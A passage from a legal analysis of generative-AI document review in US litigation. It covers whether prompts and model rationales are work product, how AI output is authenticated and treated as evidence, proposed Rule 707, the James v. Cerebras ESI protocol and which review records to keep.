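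That is narrower than the workflow in Schulte, where aiR made the final calls and people checked samples. In *AI-assisted disclosure*, Whittaker suggests that Beeler's reasoning may still interest lawyers in England and Wales, but an English party that relied on Schulte would have to address this difference in how the AI was used. Like Schulte, Gormsen offers little support for treating a model's explanation as one of the rigorous checks, because the explanation comes from the system that people are supposed to check.

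### From accepting the tool to accepting its explanations

Schulte doesn't show that courts accept aiR's explanations as proof, although a company might argue that accepting the tool means accepting the reasons it gives for every call. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) says the central point of the ruling is that the court treated aiR as a form of TAR. Courts had been approving TAR for more than a decade, and those tools typically give a document a score and no reason, so a tool can qualify as TAR without giving reasons.

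If two companies used the same language model under LinkedIn's ESI order, and one stored a rationale for every document while the other set the tool to return only a score, the rationales would not affect whether either company met the order or had to provide metrics. Both could satisfy the order by disclosing that they intend to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. Both could also resist a demand for metrics under Beeler's reasoning if their opponents identified no specific deficiency.

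A judge might look at rationales more closely if the producing party had to justify its review, as the defendants did in Victor Stanley. Suppose the pump company failed to produce Ruiz's email and the other side found the customer's copy. A rationale that attributed the leak to a badly clamped test rig could help the company trace the mistake to its instructions. The company could then reword them, run the tool again and show the judge how many more emails it found. Those results, and a fresh sample of the null set, would be better evidence than the rationale.

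Some judges may still find rationales reassuring. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* predicts that courts will recognize "explainability gaps" as a risk of generative AI, and a vendor could offer a written reason for every decision as a solution. An opponent without a technical expert might struggle to answer that. The better reply is to ask, as Peck did in his 2011 article, whether the software found the responsive documents with reasonably high recall and precision.

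## Who may see the reasons, and which records to keep

Suppose the customer's copy of Dana Ruiz's email turns up, and the other side asks for the rationale the pump company's tool wrote when it marked the email not responsive. The company may not want to hand it over, and there is no settled rule on whether it must. Berman and colleagues, lawyers at Paul Hastings, wrote in August 2026 that it "remains to be seen" whether courts will order parties to disclose a review tool's scores and explanations.

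The company could object that this is discovery on discovery. The plaintiffs in Schulte lost on that ground because they could not identify a specific deficiency. Here the missing email is a specific deficiency, so the company would probably have to rely on the work-product rule instead.

### Whether instructions and rationales are work product

Rule 26(b)(3) protects documents that a party or its representative prepares because of litigation. The other side can still get them if it shows a substantial need and has no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. A lawyer's mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories (opinion work product) have much stronger protection. The rule doesn't protect the facts in the documents, so the other side can always ask Ruiz whether the seal leaked.

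The review instructions have a good claim to the stronger protection because they record what the lawyers think the case is about. Berman and colleagues compare them to the written guidance that lawyers give human reviewers, which the other side generally can't obtain, but they don't predict that courts will accept the comparison. Relativity's *Drawing Conclusions Negotiating AI in Your ESI Protocols* presents the dispute as a negotiation between two legal teams, in which one lawyer refuses to share his criteria because they represent his legal interpretation of the matter. The opposing argument is that the criteria resemble search terms, which parties frequently exchange.

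Both arguments are partly right. Search terms and review instructions both determine which documents the other side gets. But a paragraph on why leaks from a badly clamped test rig don't count reveals much more about a lawyer's thinking than a search for "seal" near "leak" does. A judge could reasonably treat that paragraph as opinion work product but order the company to disclose a sentence that merely copies the request.

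In Warner v. Gilbarco and Morgan v. V2X, the courts held that the prompts litigants had given AI tools to prepare their own cases were protected as work product. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast episode for litigators, Twigger points out that those prompts concerned case strategy, while review instructions are used to select documents for production. She thinks lawyers have traditionally been able to keep that selection process private too.

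The company has a weaker claim to protect the rationales, because no lawyer wrote them. Its best argument is that they repeat what the lawyers wrote. A rationale such as "The leak came from the test rig, which the instructions exclude" discloses one of the criteria, and an opponent with several thousand rationales could probably reconstruct most of the instructions. But Judge Hixson held in FTC v. Uber that reviewers' coding of training documents was not protected just because it reflected lawyers' thinking. A rationale reveals more than a code does, so his reasoning doesn't settle the question.

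A court might sensibly treat most rationales as ordinary work product and give stronger protection to any passage that repeats the instructions. The other side would then have to show a substantial need to see the ordinary rationales. That would be hard to show for the rationale about Ruiz's email, because the other side can already read the email. It would have a better argument for rationales about documents it has never seen, but it would learn more from a random sample of those documents than from the tool's descriptions of them.

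The rationale for a privileged email may paraphrase the client's question to the lawyer, so the company would have to withhold or redact that rationale even if a court ordered it to disclose the others.

### Prompts in Tremblay and Shell

In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a copyright case in the Northern District of California, the authors' lawyers asked ChatGPT about their clients' books and put some of its answers in the complaint. OpenAI also wanted the tests that had not helped the authors. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to disclose them, but in August 2024 District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled that the prompts were opinion work product. The authors had to hand over the prompts and account settings behind the examples in the complaint, but could withhold the rest.

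The ruling helps a company that wants to protect its instructions, since lawyers wrote both kinds of prompt. It helps less with rationales, because the judge based the protection on the lawyers' choice of questions, and a review tool writes its rationales without a lawyer choosing the words.

Expert witnesses are less able to withhold their prompts. An expert who testifies asks the court to rely on their opinion, and the federal rules require most such experts to disclose the facts or data they considered. ACEDS reports that in Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell, an expert's prompts were discoverable. Twigger describes an expert team, apparently in the same case, that used GPT-4 models through Microsoft's Azure service. She warns that calling prompts "search terms" won't keep them private, and that parties who want to exclude AI prompts and outputs from expert discovery should name them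 in their agreement. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), only a handful of courts have addressed the question.

The pump company should therefore think carefully before having the consultant who wrote its instructions testify that the tool worked well. The other side could then ask for the consultant's prompts and the outputs the consultant relied on. A consultant who advises the lawyers but doesn't testify usually has more protection.

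### Showing a judge only the good rationales

Suppose the company attaches 20 rationales to its brief to show that the tool could recognize a seal failure. Because the company picked them from a million, they prove very little about the rest, and by attaching them it may also lose its protection for other rationales.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), a party that deliberately discloses protected material in a federal case can also lose protection for undisclosed material on the same subject, if fairness requires the court to consider the two together. If a party shows the judge 20 good rationales about leaks, the other side could argue that the judge should also read those in which the tool dismissed real leaks as test-rig problems.

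Tremblay suggests that this kind of waiver has limits, because the plaintiffs relied on favorable answers and were still allowed to withhold the unhelpful tests. But those tests were opinion work product, and the company's rationales may not be. Berman and colleagues warn that even a declaration that gives insight into the prompts could lead to a waiver argument.

The company would take less risk by reporting the results of its validation sample and describing its procedure without quoting the instructions. If it wants the judge to see rationales, it could disclose those for every document in a random sample. That would be fairer than choosing which rationales to disclose, and it would give the other side less reason to demand more.

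Deleting the rationales to avoid the problem is risky. A company might have an ordinary reason, such as cost, for never storing them. But if it deletes them after the other side has challenged the review, a judge may ask whether it destroyed evidence it had a duty to keep. Running the tool again won't recover them, because each run produces new text.

### How a rationale reaches a judge

Lawyers usually bring discovery disputes to a judge in letters or briefs, with declarations attached. The company's lawyer could attach the model's rationale for its decision on Ruiz's email to her own declaration and state when the tool ran, which instructions it used and how she retrieved the text. She can't say from personal knowledge why the model produced that decision. An expert who had tested the tool could say more, but would have to explain the tests and might have to disclose the prompts.

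The hearsay rule probably wouldn't keep the rationale out. Hearsay is a statement that someone makes outside the current hearing or trial and that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something a person asserts, and a language model is not a person. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, also thinks the rule likely doesn't apply, but his reason in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* is that the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

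The other side can ask a human reviewer what she meant by "test equipment" and whether a name influenced her. If it asks the model the same questions, it gets newly generated text, which may not explain the earlier decision. This is a good reason to give a model's rationale little weight.

Whether hearsay law has a role is disputed. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, proposes a hearsay solution for AI output in a forthcoming article, whose abstract is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He is worried about witnesses who are not experts, and writes that no rule currently squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

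The company would also have to authenticate the rationale, which means showing that it is what the company claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. The difference matters for a rationale because system records can show that the tool stored a particular sentence for Ruiz's email on March 3, but not that the sentence is true or explains the call.

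These rules have less force in a discovery dispute than at trial. Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether a privilege exists or whether evidence is admissible has to follow only the evidence rules on privilege. So the judge could consider a rationale when deciding whether Ruiz's email to Helen Marsh was privileged, even if a jury could never see that rationale. Rule 104(a) doesn't mention whether a document review was reasonable, but the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let judges decide motions on written statements, and judges often decide discovery disputes that way.

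An opponent is therefore more likely to succeed by arguing that the rationale proves little than by trying to exclude it. The privilege rules still apply, so the company doesn't lose its protection merely because the hearing is informal.

### Proposed Rule 707

A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence could eventually make some AI output harder to use at trial. Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. It applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is unclear whether it does when a party offers the output without an expert. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) says that a party offering predictive coding output today usually has to show only that the output is relevant and authentic.

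Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The committee took public comment on a first version from August 2025 to February 2026. Many people thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought the rule premature. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule and recommended no action for now.

The redraft covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The party offering the output would have to show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

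During the comment period, some people suggested unbiased validation tests as an alternative to an expert. For a review tool, that would mean something like a blind-coded random sample.

National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* predicts that the proposal will cover AI-assisted discovery tools. That may be true if a party offers a tool's output at trial. But the redraft's title refers to evidence "Presented at Trial Without an Expert", so the redraft does not seem intended for a judge deciding whether a document review was reasonable.

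The committee held an expert panel on the proposal on October 15, 2026. According to Baker Botts, the panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules. Rule 707 remains a proposal, so no court has to apply it.

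### What the parties agreed in James v. Cerebras

Parties can agree on what they must disclose without waiting for courts or committees to decide. In James v. Cerebras, authors accuse the AI company of training language models on pirated books. The parties negotiated an unusually detailed ESI protocol, and Illman, the magistrate judge from Tremblay, entered it as an order. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* dates it July 7, 2026, while Twigger gives July 6.

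Under Appendix 4, a party that uses AI to decide what to produce must disclose:

- the identity and version of each model, and where it runs;
- how the party chose the documents for AI review, and which types it left out;
- all prompts, templates and settings, with any later change to a prompt marked up and served within three business days;
- how the system scores documents, which cut-offs the party used and how many documents fell into each category;
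- who supervised the review, how many documents people read and how they checked for invented content, oversimplified summaries and wrong classifications;
- how often the party adjusted the model or prompts, and how this changed the results.

A person must also confirm every privilege decision. The party can withhold a proprietary prompt, but must log it and let the other side's lawyers inspect it.

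For validation, the party samples the documents that the AI excluded as not responsive. The sample is sized for 95% confidence with a margin of 2 percentage points, which usually means about 2,400 documents. Twigger notes that a 5-point margin would need only about a sixth as many. The party also reports recall and precision. If elusion exceeds 3%, the two sides must discuss it and take corrective measures.

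Parties who copy the 3% limit should say whether it applies to the estimated elusion or to the top of the estimate's range. If people find 70 responsive documents in a sample of 2,400, estimated elusion is 2.9%, but the true figure could be as high as about 3.6%. Parties should also keep the requirement to report recall.

Neither Twigger's detailed list nor eDiscovery Today's summary of the appendix includes a requirement to keep or disclose rationales. Twigger does say that a party must document how the AI reached every decision, which might seem to include them. The party must keep "audit materials", and someone could argue that these include rationales, though Twigger's examples are prompt logs and configuration records. Parties who want to include or exclude rationales in their own protocol would do better to name them.

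The protocol also says that lawyers remain responsible for the "accuracy and completeness" of every production. This standard could be more demanding than the reasonable inquiry Rule 26(g) requires. A lawyer who adopts the sentence without thinking might give an opponent a new argument.

The parties chose these terms, so the order is not a ruling that the federal rules require any of them. Twigger is surprised that they agreed to so much and says she would not have. She guesses that Cerebras's lawyers, whose firm also represents OpenAI, wanted to avoid the expensive discovery fights they had seen in OpenAI's copyright cases. A smaller party might not be able to afford the same terms.

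### The Justice Department's memorandum on AI records

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the underlying memorandum tells prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the system did. The records should also show the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around its use.

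The memorandum's illustrative questions include whether independent personnel can reconstruct what an AI agent did across different systems. Prosecutors should also ask whether zero data retention, in which the model provider does not store prompts and outputs, was a reasonable choice given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. In a document review with zero data retention, the copy in the review software might be the only record of what the model wrote.

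The memorandum is about corporate compliance in federal investigations and prosecutions, not civil discovery. According to Robinson, it creates no new legal obligations and prescribes no method of keeping records. An opponent in a civil case can't use it to demand a company's rationales, but the memorandum's test is still useful to a review team choosing which records to keep.

### Which records to keep

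A review team should decide which records to keep before it runs the tool, because it may not be able to recover an old model version or the exact text the model received. It should also give each run an identifier and include that identifier in every related record. Otherwise, a lawyer could match a decision with a reason the model wrote under the wrong version of the instructions.

The table shows how the main records relate to the four claims a party might make: that a decision is correct, that the model made it for the stated reason, that the review found enough of the relevant documents, and that people supervised the process. Keeping a record does not determine whether the other side may see it.

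| Record | What to keep | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model, tool version, settings and date of each run | None by itself, but a checker needs it to interpret the other records |
| Instructions and changes | Every version, with the author, date and reason for each change | People supervised the process |
| Input text | The exact text that the model received, including any instructions the vendor added, if available | The call is correct, because a checker can see whether text was missing; it also makes tests of the stated reason possible |
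| Raw output | The original score, rationale, consideration, citations and any error message | The call is correct, if someone checks the output against the document; only weak evidence of the model's real reason |
| Reruns and tests | Unchanged reruns, edited documents, controls and all results, including failures | The model made the call for the stated reason, but only for the influences the team tested |
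| Sample coding | How the team drew the random sample, the lawyers' blind codes, later changes and the calculations | The review found enough; also whether the sampled calls are correct |
| Overrides | The original call, the new call, who changed it, when and why | People supervised the process; also that the changed call is correct, if the reviewer read the document |
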